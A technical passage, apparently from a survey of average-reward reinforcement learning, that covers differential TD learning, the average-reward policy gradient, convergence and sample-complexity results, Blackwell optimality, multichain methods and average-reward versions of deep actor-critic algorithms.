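A standard correction, importance sampling, gives each observed action more weight if the policy of interest would take it more often. Here it makes the estimate worse. It correctly replaces the mixture of running and repairing in the worn state with repairing alone, but it still counts the worn state as half of all steps, whereas an agent that always repaired would find the machine worn on only one step in 11. The estimate becomes half of 5 plus half of −7, which is −1.

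The temporal-difference error gets around this problem because the Bellman equation holds in each state separately. Rearranged, it reads

r̄ = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

With correct values, the right-hand side has the same expected value in every state, so it doesn't matter how often the agent visits each one. For the good machine, r + h(s′) − h(s) is 5 on nine steps out of ten and 5 − 10.91 on the tenth, which averages 3.91. Repairing the worn machine gives −7 + 10.91, which is also 3.91.

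For Q-learning, the equality also holds for suboptimal actions. Running the worn machine earns 3, and its value is 0.91 below that of the best action in that state, so r + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) is again 3.91. R-learning therefore did not need to ignore exploratory steps. Singh dropped that restriction in 1994, as Naik notes, but held one reference value at zero to stop the values in the table from drifting.

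Until the value estimates are correct, their errors affect the estimate of the average reward. Even afterwards, the temporal-difference error can be noisier than the error of a plain average. Naik's thesis gives an example in which a coin toss in effect decides whether the next two rewards will both be +1 or both be −1. The temporal-difference error includes both rewards at once, and its variance is 2, compared with 0.5 for the error of a plain average.

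This caused no visible disadvantage in the two-loop task from the previous section. Wan and colleagues evaluated a policy that chose between the loops at random, using data from that same policy. Across the settings they tried, estimating the average reward from the temporal-difference error gave value estimates at least as accurate as using a plain average, and was less sensitive to the step sizes. The estimates also converged when the data came from a policy that went left nine times out of ten.

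### The average-reward policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods can also maximise the average reward. They need its gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise r̄ fastest. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and d(s), as before, for the share of its time that the agent spends there. The gradient is

∇r̄ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a),

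where the outer sum is over states and the inner one over actions. Q(s, a) is now the differential value of taking action a and then following the current policy.

The derivation starts from the Bellman equation. A state's value h(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions, and Q(s, a) is r(s, a) − r̄ plus the expected value of the next state. Differentiating and solving for ∇r̄ gives, in every state,

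∇r̄ = Σ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s) ∇h(s′) − ∇h(s).

Averaging this over states with weights d(s) makes the last two terms cancel, for the same reason that the weighted discounted value in the previous section reduced to r̄/(1−γ).

This formula needs no second term for changes in how often the agent visits each state, unlike the formula with discounted action values. The unknown constant in the values does not affect the gradient, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0.

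Suppose the policy repairs the machine with probability one half whenever it is worn. The machine is then worn on one step in six, and repairing is worth 1.67 more than running. The formula gives a slope of 1.67/6, or about 0.28, so raising the repair probability by 0.01 adds about 0.0028 to the average reward. Differentiating the average reward directly, which is (4p + 0.3)/(p + 0.1) for a repair probability p, gives the same slope.

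The derivation assumes that r̄ changes smoothly with the policy, which is not always true. Suppose an agent starts in a room that gives no reward and can move to one that gives a reward of 1 per step, where it then stays. The average reward is 0 if the agent never moves but jumps to 1 if it has any positive probability of moving, so r̄ has no gradient where that probability is 0. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) accordingly describes policy-gradient methods as valid under narrower conditions than RVI Q-learning, though the most widely used in practice, particularly in robotics.

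### Convergence in weakly communicating problems

A decision problem is weakly communicating if the agent can reach every state from every other under some policy, ignoring any states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The best average reward is then the same from every starting state. The machine problem is weakly communicating because the machine can wear out and the owner can repair it, but the previous section's problem of the robot with two pits is not.

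Weakly communicating MDPs are the broadest class in which an agent can be sure of finding an optimal policy from one unbroken stream of experience, according to a 2009 result by Bartlett and Tewari cited in Wan and Sutton's *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022). Outside this class, a single wrong move may permanently cut the agent off from states it has not yet explored.

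The 2001 proof for RVI Q-learning covered only unichain problems, in which every policy settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Many ordinary tasks fall outside that class. Wan and Sutton give an example with two states, where staying in either state gives a reward of 0 and switching to the other gives a reward of −1. Staying is optimal in both states, and a policy that always stays has two separate groups, each containing one state.

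In this example, the Bellman equation doesn't determine even the differences between values. The values of the two states can differ by anything from 0 to 1, because a gap of that size never makes switching better than staying. The earlier proofs assumed that all solutions differ only by a constant, so they don't apply here.

Wan and colleagues proved in 2024 that RVI Q-learning, including differential Q-learning, still converges with probability 1 in weakly communicating problems. The table approaches a bounded, connected set of solutions to the Bellman equation and may keep drifting within it, but every solution leads to an optimal policy and the same average reward. The theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, with no action falling too far behind the others, and the step sizes to shrink at a suitable rate. States that the agent leaves for good are an exception,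 because it visits them too few times to learn their values.

The proofs of the older results also needed repair. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) reports gaps in the part that shows the estimates stay bounded. The 2001 proof relied on an unproved assertion, and later proofs contained an incorrect argument. Yu, Wan and Sutton closed the gap with a general theorem in a companion paper. They also found conditions under which the table converges to a single solution, with step sizes that shrink like 1/n or slightly faster. The solution it reaches depends on the agent's history.

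These theorems don't show how long learning takes. They also don't strictly apply to the queueing experiment, which used a constant step size so that the agent could keep adapting. The next section covers how much data an agent needs and what can be done in multichain problems such as the one with two pits.

### Actions of varying duration

An assembly robot may need thousands of small joint movements to position one part, so it is easier to plan with larger actions such as "grasp" or "place". Researchers call these larger actions options. Options can take different amounts of time, and a problem whose actions vary in duration is called a semi-Markov decision process. The natural objective is then reward per unit of time, meaning total reward divided by total time.

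The Bellman equation needs only one change. Instead of subtracting r̄ for each action, it subtracts r̄ times the action's duration τ:

Q(s, a) = E[r − r̄τ + max Q(s′, ·)].

The term r̄τ is the reward the agent could have collected elsewhere in the same time. If the best policy averages a reward of 3 per minute, an action that gives 10 but takes four minutes falls 2 short of r̄τ, which is 12, while one that gives 3 in one minute matches it. In differential Q-learning for options, the agent also learns each option's average duration. It uses this estimate in place of τ and divides the temporal-difference error by it before updating the table.

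Yu and colleagues proved that a more general form of RVI Q-learning converges in weakly communicating problems with varying durations. The algorithm computes ρ from its table, and when every entry rises by the same amount, their theorem requires only that ρ rise, whereas earlier theory required it to rise in fixed proportion.

*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) compares two existing ways to estimate the average reward and proposes another. SMART divides all the reward so far by all the time so far, so it responds slowly when conditions change. Relaxed-SMART divides a recent average of rewards by a recent average of durations. Shtossel and colleagues object that this ignores which reward came with which duration. Their algorithm, Harmonic R-learning, divides each action's reward r by its duration τ and takes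 the harmonic mean of these rates, handling positive and negative rates separately.

The harmonic mean gives the correct average speed over equal distances, such as 26.7 km/h for a car that drives one stretch at 20 km/h and an equal stretch at 40 km/h. It can give the wrong reward rate when actions earn unequal rewards, as they usually do. If one action earns 1 in one hour and another earns 9 in three hours, the agent has earned 10 in four hours, or 2.5 an hour, but the harmonic mean of the two rates, 1 and 3, is 1.5. Shtossel and colleagues define the objective as total reward over total time and prove that the harmonic mean can differ from it, so their estimate can be wrong by their own definition. They also describe the method as a generalisation of R-learning that gives the ordinary average when every action takes one unit of time. This is incorrect, because rewards of 1 and 3 would again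 give 1.5 instead of 2.

The experiments had mixed results. In an artificial task with two states, the agent chose between actions whose rewards and durations changed over time. Harmonic R-learning chose the intended action under many more settings than the other two algorithms, whose success fell to zero on the harder versions. But in those versions, the intended action became the better one only after training had ended. In one case this happened around step 4,500, while training ended at step 1,000, so choosing that action can't be evidence that the algorithm estimated the reward rate accurately during training.

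Shtossel and colleagues also simulated trading on minute-by-minute Bitcoin prices from 2012 to 2025. Harmonic R-learning had no advantage when durations were random, but it earned more than both alternatives in most comparisons when the experimenters made durations grow with the rewards. The harmonic mean may therefore be a useful heuristic in some changing environments, but total reward divided by total time remains the right measure when conditions are stable. The comparison left out the options algorithms with convergence proofs, because Shtossel and colleagues took SMART and Relaxed-SMART to be the only existing methods.

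### When outcomes compound

The average reward contains an expected value, which is an average over many imagined runs of the same policy, but a real agent gets only one run. A reward process is ergodic if the average over one endless run equals the average over many runs. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that optimising the expected value can be a mistake when these averages differ.

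The first example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% chance that somebody in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected score per trip, about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

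This example counts against averaging over trips, but not against the long-run average reward defined above. The safe route earns 80 points in 20 steps, or 4 per step forever. The direct route has a long-run average of 0, because the robot is eventually destroyed and earns nothing afterwards. The safe route is therefore optimal under the average-reward objective. Learning this is difficult, since destruction is permanent and the problem is not weakly communicating.

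The second example is harder to answer. An agent starts with 100 and repeatedly stakes a fraction of its wealth on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40%. An agent that stakes everything gains 5% per toss in expectation. After two tosses its wealth is 225, 90, 90 or 36 with equal probability. The mean is 110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many tosses, with about as many heads as tails, the agent loses about 5% per toss. The expected value keeps growing because of a few extremely lucky runs, while nearly every agent eventually loses almost all its wealth.

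Baumann and colleagues point out that an average-reward agent would still stake everything, because it takes the expectation before comparing policies. Over any fixed number of tosses, staking everything gives the highest expected average. But as the number of tosses increases, the expected average grows without limit for any positive stake, so the long-run objective can't rank these stakes. PPO, the widely used algorithm from the first section, bet less aggressively when trained on this game but still lost money.

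The objection applies only to some problems. Baumann and colleagues prove that the two averages agree in the long run if the problem has finitely many states and the policy settles into a single group of them without cycling at a fixed period. The factory machine meets these conditions, but the coin game does not, because each reward depends on accumulated wealth, which has no upper limit. The averages can also differ when the environment changes over time or when other agents are learning too.

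Three groups of researchers have proposed remedies, and each improved the agent's performance on the coin game. One method learns a transformation of the return from data and then trains the agent on changes in the transformed return. For wealth that grows by multiplication, the appropriate transformation is the logarithm. Because the method needs a recorded sequence of returns to learn the transformation, it works only with algorithms that finish a run before updating the policy.

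Another approach adds the long-run growth rate to the usual discounted objective and estimates it by a geometric mean over a sliding window of recent steps. So far it works only with a finite list of actions, and the engineer has to tune both the window length and the weight on growth. The third leaves the rewards unchanged but has the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode, so that it experiences the compounding. This requires learning how the state develops over time, which is difficult in complex environments. All three have been used only on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

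In the coin game, ordinary average-reward methods work if the reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth, because this reward does not depend on how rich the agent is. Staking everything then has an average reward of about −0.053 per toss, so wealth typically shrinks. The best stake is a quarter of the agent's wealth, with which wealth typically grows by about 0.6% per toss. This solution requires the designer to know in advance that wealth compounds and that long-run growth is what matters. A designer who knows neither would need something like the learned transformation.

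## What can be guaranteed without a discount factor

The average reward doesn't depend on what an agent collects before it settles into its final pattern of behaviour, so it can't distinguish policies that differ only in their early rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher illustrate this with a task that has three states and a single choice. Both options give a total reward of 2 and end in a state with no further reward, but one gives the reward sooner. Suppose the fast option gives 2 immediately and the slow one gives 1 on each of two steps. Both have an average reward of 0. Both also have a differential value of 2 at the start, because each gives 2 more in total than a constant reward of 0 would.

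A guarantee of the best average reward is generally useless in episodic tasks. If the designer represents the end of an episode as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, every policy has an average reward of 0, so even a bad policy meets the guarantee.

### A ladder of criteria

In 1969 Veinott proposed a sequence of criteria, numbered from n = −1 upwards, that break such ties. A policy with discounted values V is n-discount optimal if, for every starting state s and every rival policy with values V′,

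lim (V(s) − V′(s)) / (1−γ)ⁿ ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

When γ is near 1, a discounted value is close to r̄/(1−γ) plus the differential value. Setting n = −1 multiplies the difference between two policies' discounted values by 1−γ, which leaves only the difference in average reward in the limit. Setting n = 0 compares the differential values of policies with equal average reward. Each later criterion divides by 1−γ once more, so it can distinguish policies whose values differ by less. In the three-state task, the discounted value is 2 for the fast option and 1+γ for the other. Their difference, 1−γ, vanishes in the limit at n = −1 and n = 0, but at n = 1 it is divided by 1−γ, which gives 1 in favour of the fast option.

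In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) handle the higher orders by replacing the reward on each step with minus the differential value of the current state, then adding up the results as before. In effect, this penalizes the agent on every step for the reward it has yet to collect. The fast option spends one step in a state with differential value 2, so it scores −2. The slow option passes through states with values 2 and 1, so it scores −3.

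| n | Quantity compared | Fast option | Slow option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | average reward | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | differential value | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | next-order value | −2 | −3 |

A policy that meets one criterion also meets all the earlier ones. In a problem with S states, no criterion after n = S excludes any more policies. A policy that meets them all is Blackwell optimal: it has the highest discounted value in every state for every γ sufficiently close to 1.

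### The Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest threshold above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. An engineer who knew this threshold could solve an ordinary discounted problem with any γ between it and 1 and get a policy that meets every criterion from average optimality to Blackwell optimality.

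They prove that every finite problem has such a threshold below 1. A policy's discounted values solve a set of linear equations whose coefficients contain γ, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is then also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. A finite problem has finitely many states and finitely many policies that pick one action per state, so there is a last point at which any two policies' values cross, and no ranking changes beyond it. For the factory machine, the only crossing is at γ = 10/11, or about 0.91.

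The definition differs slightly from an older one, in a way that can matter. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent has three options. The first pays 1 at once, the second pays 6 after one step and −8 after two, and the third pays 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two. Only the first is Blackwell-optimal, and it is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 the third option is also worth exactly 1, so an algorithm that solves the problem at 3/4 may return it, although its undiscounted total is only 8/9. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4 under this definition. Dewanto and Gallagher use the same symbol for the lower value, 1/2.

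An engineer can't find the threshold by raising γ until the best policy stops changing. Grand-Clément and Petrik show how to build a problem where the optimal policy alternates between two policies as γ rises, switching at any chosen values of γ. One policy could be optimal from γ = 0.5 to γ = 0.9999 and the other just above that.

They do derive an upper bound that needs no assumption about which states can reach which. Suppose all the rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m. The crossings are then roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and 1 is always a root as well. Two different roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together, so the last crossing must keep a minimum distance from 1. With S states, and with no reward larger in size than R/m, this distance exceeds

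η = 1 / (2N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N), where N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S·R·m^(2S)·4^S.

For the factory machine, S is 2, m is 10 and R is 70, which makes η about 10⁻²⁵. The bound therefore requires an effective horizon of about 8 × 10²⁴ steps, although 11 are enough. It still has theoretical value, because the number of digits in η grows slowly enough for linear programming to solve the discounted problem in polynomial time. In ordinary computer arithmetic, though, 1 − 10⁻²⁵ rounds to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that setting γ too close to 1 can be counterproductive, because rounding hides the small differences that the higher criteria depend on.

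### Learning the best policy without knowing it

The bound also assumes exact knowledge of the probabilities and rewards. Boone and Tuynman ask what an agent can achieve when it has to estimate them, starting with a problem that has one unknown number, θ. Staying in state 1 gives a reward of 2 per step, and staying in state 2 gives 2 + θ. Moving from state 2 to state 1 gives 3, and moving back gives 0. All rewards are noisy.

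If θ is positive, the agent should settle in state 2, and if θ is negative, it should settle in state 1. At θ = 0 both plans average 2 per step, but settling in state 1 has the higher differential values because the agent can receive the reward of 3 on the way there and never has to make the move with zero reward. The Blackwell discount factor jumps at this point. It is 2/(2+θ) for small positive θ, so about 0.995 at θ = 0.01 and 0.9995 at θ = 0.001, but it is 0 at θ = 0. Better estimates of θ therefore don't lead to better estimates of the Blackwell discount factor.

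Estimating θ and adopting the plan that is best for the estimate fails when θ = 0. The estimate is positive about half the time however much data the agent has, so this method recommends the wrong plan about half the time. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, instead treats near-ties as ties. After t steps, if two actions differ by less than about t^(−1/4) on one criterion, it compares them on the next. Estimation errors shrink faster than this tolerance, roughly as t^(−1/2), so at θ = 0 the algorithm eventually treats the average rewards as tied and the agent settles in state 1. If θ is 0.1, the tolerance drops below θ after about 10,000 steps, and the agent switches to state 2. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of a wrong recommendation goes to zero for every criterion on the ladder, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other.

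Knowing when to stop is harder, because no rule can have a small chance of error for every θ and also be sure to stop at θ = 0. Suppose that at θ = 0 the agent stops after finitely many steps and declares state 1 the right place to settle. With a tiny positive θ, it would see almost the same data and make the same declaration, which would be wrong.

Boone and Tuynman prove that, in general, a learner with vanishing error can also stop with a guarantee if and only if the problem has a single Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if no single change of action looks better when judged by the policy's own average reward and differential values. At θ = 0 both plans are Bellman optimal. For an agent that plans to settle in state 1, state 2 is worth 1 more than state 1, and staying in state 2 for another step is exactly as good as leaving. For an agent that plans to settle in state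 2, state 1 is worth 2 less than state 2, and staying in state 1 for another step is exactly as good as leaving. When a problem has several Bellman-optimal policies, at least two of them can each become the only policy with the highest average reward after an arbitrarily small change to the problem.

The condition is the same for every criterion. An agent that optimizes only average reward can't stop at θ = 0 either, even though both plans are optimal by that criterion. Where the condition holds, Boone and Tuynman give a stopping rule. The agent computes how far the true problem could be from its estimate, and stops once every problem within that distance of the estimate has the same unique Bellman-optimal policy.

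### How much data a nearly optimal average takes

These difficulties disappear if the agent will accept an average reward that falls short of the best by up to ε. In the example, either plan is then acceptable as long as θ is no larger than ε. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, worked out how much data this takes when the learner has a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. In weakly communicating problems with known rewards between 0 and 1, the number of draws is of the order of

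SA·H/ε².

S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. H is the difference between the highest and lowest differential values under a Blackwell-optimal policy, or the most reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad position. No algorithm can improve on the formula for all such problems, except in the constants and logarithms it leaves out. With 100 states, 10 actions, H = 20 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 200 million draws.

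Zurek and Chen get this result by solving a discounted problem. The learner draws the same number of samples for every action in every state, estimates the transition probabilities and adds tiny random amounts to the rewards to break ties. It then finds the best discounted policy for the estimated problem with γ = 1 − ε/(12H), which gives an effective horizon of 24,000 steps in the example. The discount factor is only a setting of the algorithm, since the guarantee concerns only the average reward.

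Zurek and Chen use less data than an earlier lower bound seems to require. Earlier work had proved that learning a discounted problem to within an error of ε′ in value can take SA/((1−γ)³ε′²) draws. The reduction needs an ε′ of about H and uses an effective horizon of 12H/ε, so this lower bound is on the order of SA·H/ε³. That is 1/ε times more than Zurek and Chen use, or 100 times more at ε = 0.01. But the lower bound applies to the worst problem for a given γ, which has slow dynamics that match the effective horizon. Zurek and Chen take the problem as given and fit γ to it. The data requirement is then SA·H/((1−γ)²ε′²), which grows with the square of the effective horizon instead of its cube.

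The saving comes from a tighter bound on the variance of the discounted return. The return can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so a crude bound on its variance is 1/(1−γ)². But most of each state's value is the constant r̄/(1−γ), and the agent's state after H steps changes its expected future return by only about H. Each block of H steps therefore adds about H² to the variance. The effective horizon contains 1/((1−γ)H) such blocks, so the total variance is about H/(1−γ).

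### Doing without H

To set γ, the learner has to know H or an upper bound on it. Zurek and Chen prove that it can't estimate H first. For any number of samples, there are two problems, each with four states and one action, that the learner can't reliably tell apart, although H is 1 in one and arbitrarily large in the other. The difference in H can come from a transition too rare to appear in the data.

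Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, avoid this problem by using the data to choose the discount factor. With n samples of each action in each state, the learner tries every effective horizon that is a power of two between √n and n, which gives ten candidates when n is a million. For each one, it solves the estimated problem and computes a lower bound on the resulting policy's true average reward. The bound is 1−γ times the lowest estimated value, minus a penalty that grows with the spread of the estimated values and shrinks as n grows. The learner keeps the policy with the highest bound. This method matches the SA·H/ε² rate without requiring H as an input, because the penalty depends only on quantities the learner can compute.

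If the designer specifies ε instead of n, the learner repeatedly doubles its data and also computes an upper bound on the best achievable average. It stops when the upper bound is within ε of the lower bound. However, the constants in the proof are so large that the penalty exceeds 1 until the learner has more than ten million samples of each action in each state. Until then, the lower bound is trivial if rewards are between 0 and 1.

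Another algorithm in the 2025 paper needs fewer samples when some simple policy is almost as good as the best one. Suppose H is 100, but another policy has a spread of 1 and earns only 0.005 less per step than the best policy. For ε = 0.01, the number of samples needed for each action in each state falls from the order of a million to about 40,000.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (Lee, Bravo and Cominetti, 2025) does without both H and the discount factor. Its algorithm updates a table of action values and never stores the transition probabilities. Without γ, such updates may not converge. In the three-state loop from the previous section, if we start from zero and subtract the average reward at each update, the values of A, B and C cycle through (2, −1, −1), (1, −2, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The algorithm takes a weighted average of each update and the starting guess, with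 weight 2/(k+2) on the guess in round k. If the transition probabilities are known, this anchoring guarantees that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

The learner can also measure the error. If one more update would raise every entry in the learner's table by at least l and at most u, the policy that follows that table falls short of the best average by no more than u − l. Lee and colleagues use this bound in a stopping rule that is certain to end the search eventually, but the rule increases the data required by a factor of H. The table gives the data requirements for the example above, without constants and logarithms.

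| Method | Needs H in advance | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction, analysed with the general discounted bound | yes | 20 billion |
| Reduction with γ = 1 − ε/(12H), Zurek and Chen, 2024 | yes | 200 million |
| γ chosen from the data, Zurek and Chen, 2025 | no | 200 million |
| Anchored updates, Lee and colleagues | no | 4 billion |

All these figures assume a simulator. An agent that learns from one continuous stream of experience can't sample arbitrary states, and the theory for that case is much further from practice. Boone and Zhang published an algorithm in 2024 that eventually learns at the optimal rate without knowing H. According to Zurek and Chen, its guarantee of that rate appears to apply only after on the order of S⁴⁰A²⁰H¹⁰ steps. With ten states and two actions, this is at least 10⁴⁶ steps.

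### When mistakes are permanent

Everything so far assumes that the best average reward is the same from every state, which can fail in multichain problems that are not weakly communicating. Zurek and Chen's 2024 paper gives a small example. In the starting state, a risky action gives a reward of 1 per step but has a 1/T chance each time of moving the agent to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A safe action moves the agent to a state where the reward is 0.5 forever. The safe action has the higher long-run average reward, because an agent that keeps taking the risky action will eventually reach the zero-reward state with probability 1.

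H is 0 in this example, but the learner needs about T samples to see one fall. A discounting agent also keeps taking the risk unless its effective horizon exceeds T + 1 steps. Zurek and Chen add a second quantity, B, the longest time any policy is expected to spend in states it will eventually leave for good. With H + B in place of H, the reduction and the data requirement hold for every finite problem, and again no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

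The learning rules of the previous section fail here because they subtract a single estimate ρ from every reward. Each state s now has its own best average, r̄(s), and the theory needs two equations, one nested inside the other:

r̄(s) = max Σ p(s′ | s, a) r̄(s′)

h(s) = max [r(s, a) − r̄(s) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′)].

The maximum in the second equation covers only the actions that achieve the maximum in the first. In the example, the risky action gives (1 − 1/T) × 0.5 in the first equation, which is less than 0.5, so the first equation rules it out regardless of its reward. With the second equation alone, the risky action would come out ahead, because its reward is 0.5 more than the average and the true differential values are all 0.

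Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, extend the policy gradient to such problems. They consider only policies that give every action some positive probability. All these policies agree on which states the agent keeps revisiting and which it eventually leaves for good, and among them the average reward changes continuously. For the states that the agent revisits, the gradient has the same form as before. For each state that it leaves, the gradient has the extra term

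m(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) r̄(s, a),

where m(s) is the expected number of visits to s and r̄(s, a) is the long-run average after taking action a there. Suppose T is 10 and the agent chooses between the safe and risky actions at random. It expects to make 1.82 choices. Its long-run average is 0.5 after a safe choice and 0.41 after a risky one, so the slope is 1.82 × 0.09, or about 0.17. Raising the probability of the safe action by 0.01 thus adds about 0.0017 to the average.

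Their algorithm keeps every action's probability above a minimum, α, and converges to the best policy that meets this minimum. On a toll-collection task with ten states, that policy earns (1−α)/(1+α) per step, which is 0.82 at α = 0.1 and 0.998 at α = 0.001, compared with an optimum of 1. In theory, the amount of data required grows steeply, as 1/ε¹³ with a constant step size and as 1/ε⁶ with growing step sizes. Setting the growing step sizes requires knowing a constant of the problem.

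A more serious limitation is that the guarantee compares the result only with other policies that give every action a positive probability. For example, an agent on a ledge might receive a reward of 1 per step for staying put, while stepping off leads to a pit where the reward is always 0. Any policy that gives stepping off a positive probability will eventually fall and average 0, so the guarantee ensures only an average of 0, although always staying put would average 1. Lee and Ryu tested their method on two small tasks in which this gap doesn't arise.

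The algorithm in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) can handle the ledge. It needs a list of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. It uses the list to split the states into groups within which the agent can move freely and stay indefinitely, plus leftover states that the agent can only pass through. It begins with the groups that have no exit, sets aside the states that must lead to them, forbids all actions that leave the remaining states, and repeats the procedure on what is left.

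Inside each group, RVI Q-learning estimates the best average reward the agent can earn by staying. A second learner treats each group as a single state, where the agent can either stop and receive the group's average as a one-off reward or take an exit for no reward. This is an ordinary episodic problem, and its best total reward from any starting point equals the best long-run average reward from there in the original problem. On the ledge, stopping gives a reward of 1 and stepping off leads to a group whose average reward is 0, so the agent stays. Yu and Heidt prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 and that, after some finite time, every policy the algorithm produces has the best possible average reward. They don't bound how long this takes. The agent may also need several runs or a simulator, because a single run can end in a region with no way back to the others.

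Like the average reward, the algorithm takes no account of early rewards. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, the agent must reach a certain state before it can enter a region where each step gives a reward of 1. A direct route to that state gives a reward of −K, while a detour of one extra step gives 2. Both routes lead to the same average, and a version of the algorithm that looks for the quickest way into the region takes the direct route, however large K is. Yu and Heidt therefore add two algorithms that also take account of differential values, and both consistently collected more early reward in their preliminary experiments. The one that aims for nearly the best differential values estimates them from discounted values with γ close to 1, so it still has a discount factor as a setting.

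## Average reward with neural networks: the experiments

A robot's joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many values, so its designer has to use a neural network. The tabular convergence proofs don't cover neural networks, so experiments are needed to find out whether dropping the discount factor helps.

Most of these experiments use Atari games or Mujoco, a physics simulator in which the agent moves the joints of a simple robot. Each Mujoco task is named after its robot. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two and Ant has four.

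### Converting a discounted algorithm

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their values. Training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards a target, r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the actor's choice in the next state. To convert such an algorithm to average reward, the designer replaces this target with r − ρ + Q(s′, a′), where ρ is an estimate of the average reward. Most of the other code can stay the same.

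The designer also has to decide how to estimate ρ and how to stop the values from drifting. Adding a constant to every value leaves the average-reward Bellman equation satisfied, so the equation doesn't determine the overall level of the network's outputs. Many benchmark tasks also end when the robot falls, while the average-reward formulation assumes that the steps continue forever. The usual solution is to treat a fall as a move to a new starting position and give the agent a penalty, called the reset cost.

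*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) describes early conversions of discounted algorithms to average reward. In 2021, Zhang and Ross converted TRPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy. Their guarantee of improvement depends on Kemeny's constant, the average time a policy takes to reach a state drawn at random according to how often the policy visits each one. They subtracted 100 from the reward at each reset. The same year, Ma and colleagues converted PPO and added a penalty to the critic's training to limit drift. Both groups reported better results than the discounted originals.

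In 2023 Saxena and colleagues adapted DDPG to average reward. DDPG can learn from stored experience, and its actor outputs one definite action. Their version did better than the two algorithms from 2021. In 2024 Hisaki and Ono introduced RVI-SAC, which adds the reference values of RVI Q-learning to soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the strongest discounted algorithms for robot control.

### Average-reward soft actor-critic

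SAC pays the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, which helps it explore and makes the policy more robust. Adamczyk and colleagues keep this bonus in their average-reward version, ASAC. It maximises the long-run average of

r − (1/β) log(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)),

where π₀ is a reference policy and β sets how much the reward counts relative to the bonus. If π₀ treats all actions alike, the second term favours randomness. The critic's target becomes

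r − θ + Q(s′, a′) − (1/β) log(π(a′ | s′)/π₀(a′ | s′)),

where θ is the estimated average, bonus included. After drawing a batch of stored experience, the algorithm moves θ towards the batch's own average. To prevent drift, it subtracts the value of one fixed reference point, the state and action whose coordinates are all zero, from the values in the target.

This subtraction should also compensate for errors in θ. Stored rewards come partly from older policies, so their average can be wrong for the current one. But the algorithm subtracts θ plus the reference value from each reward. If the critic fits its targets exactly, this sum equals the correct average even when θ doesn't, just as in RVI Q-learning.

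ASAC sets its reset cost at ten times a running average of recent rewards, so the penalty matches the scale of the task. As written, the formula would turn the penalty into a bonus whenever the average reward is negative. Adamczyk and colleagues call the choice of the best reset cost an open question.

They also prove that the actor's update doesn't lower the average reward, including the bonus, if the new policy makes each action's probability proportional to π₀(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a)). The proof assumes exact values, which a neural network doesn't provide.

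The experiments covered HalfCheetah, Ant, Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, with 20 runs of each algorithm. The baselines were the converted versions of TRPO, PPO and DDPG. Adamczyk and colleagues report the scores as learning curves, without a table of final numbers. ASAC learned fastest and finished with the highest scores. The baselines made no meaningful progress on some of the harder tasks, such as Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid.

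All the algorithms were scored by their undiscounted return over ten test episodes. The baselines used the settings from their original papers, apart from a larger memory for DDPG. ASAC mostly used SAC's defaults, with a different β for Swimmer and Humanoid. None of these algorithms has a γ to tune, so the comparison provides little evidence about discounting. ASAC's advantage could come from the features it inherits from SAC, including the exploration bonus.

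The more relevant comparison is with SAC itself, which ASAC outperformed on the tasks Adamczyk and colleagues tried. On Swimmer, SAC did poorly at its default γ of 0.99 but solved the task once they had tuned γ carefully. Using average reward made that tuning unnecessary. They don't describe tuning γ for the other tasks, so part of ASAC's lead there may come from a poor default γ. They left a comparison with RVI-SAC to future work.

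### Reward centering

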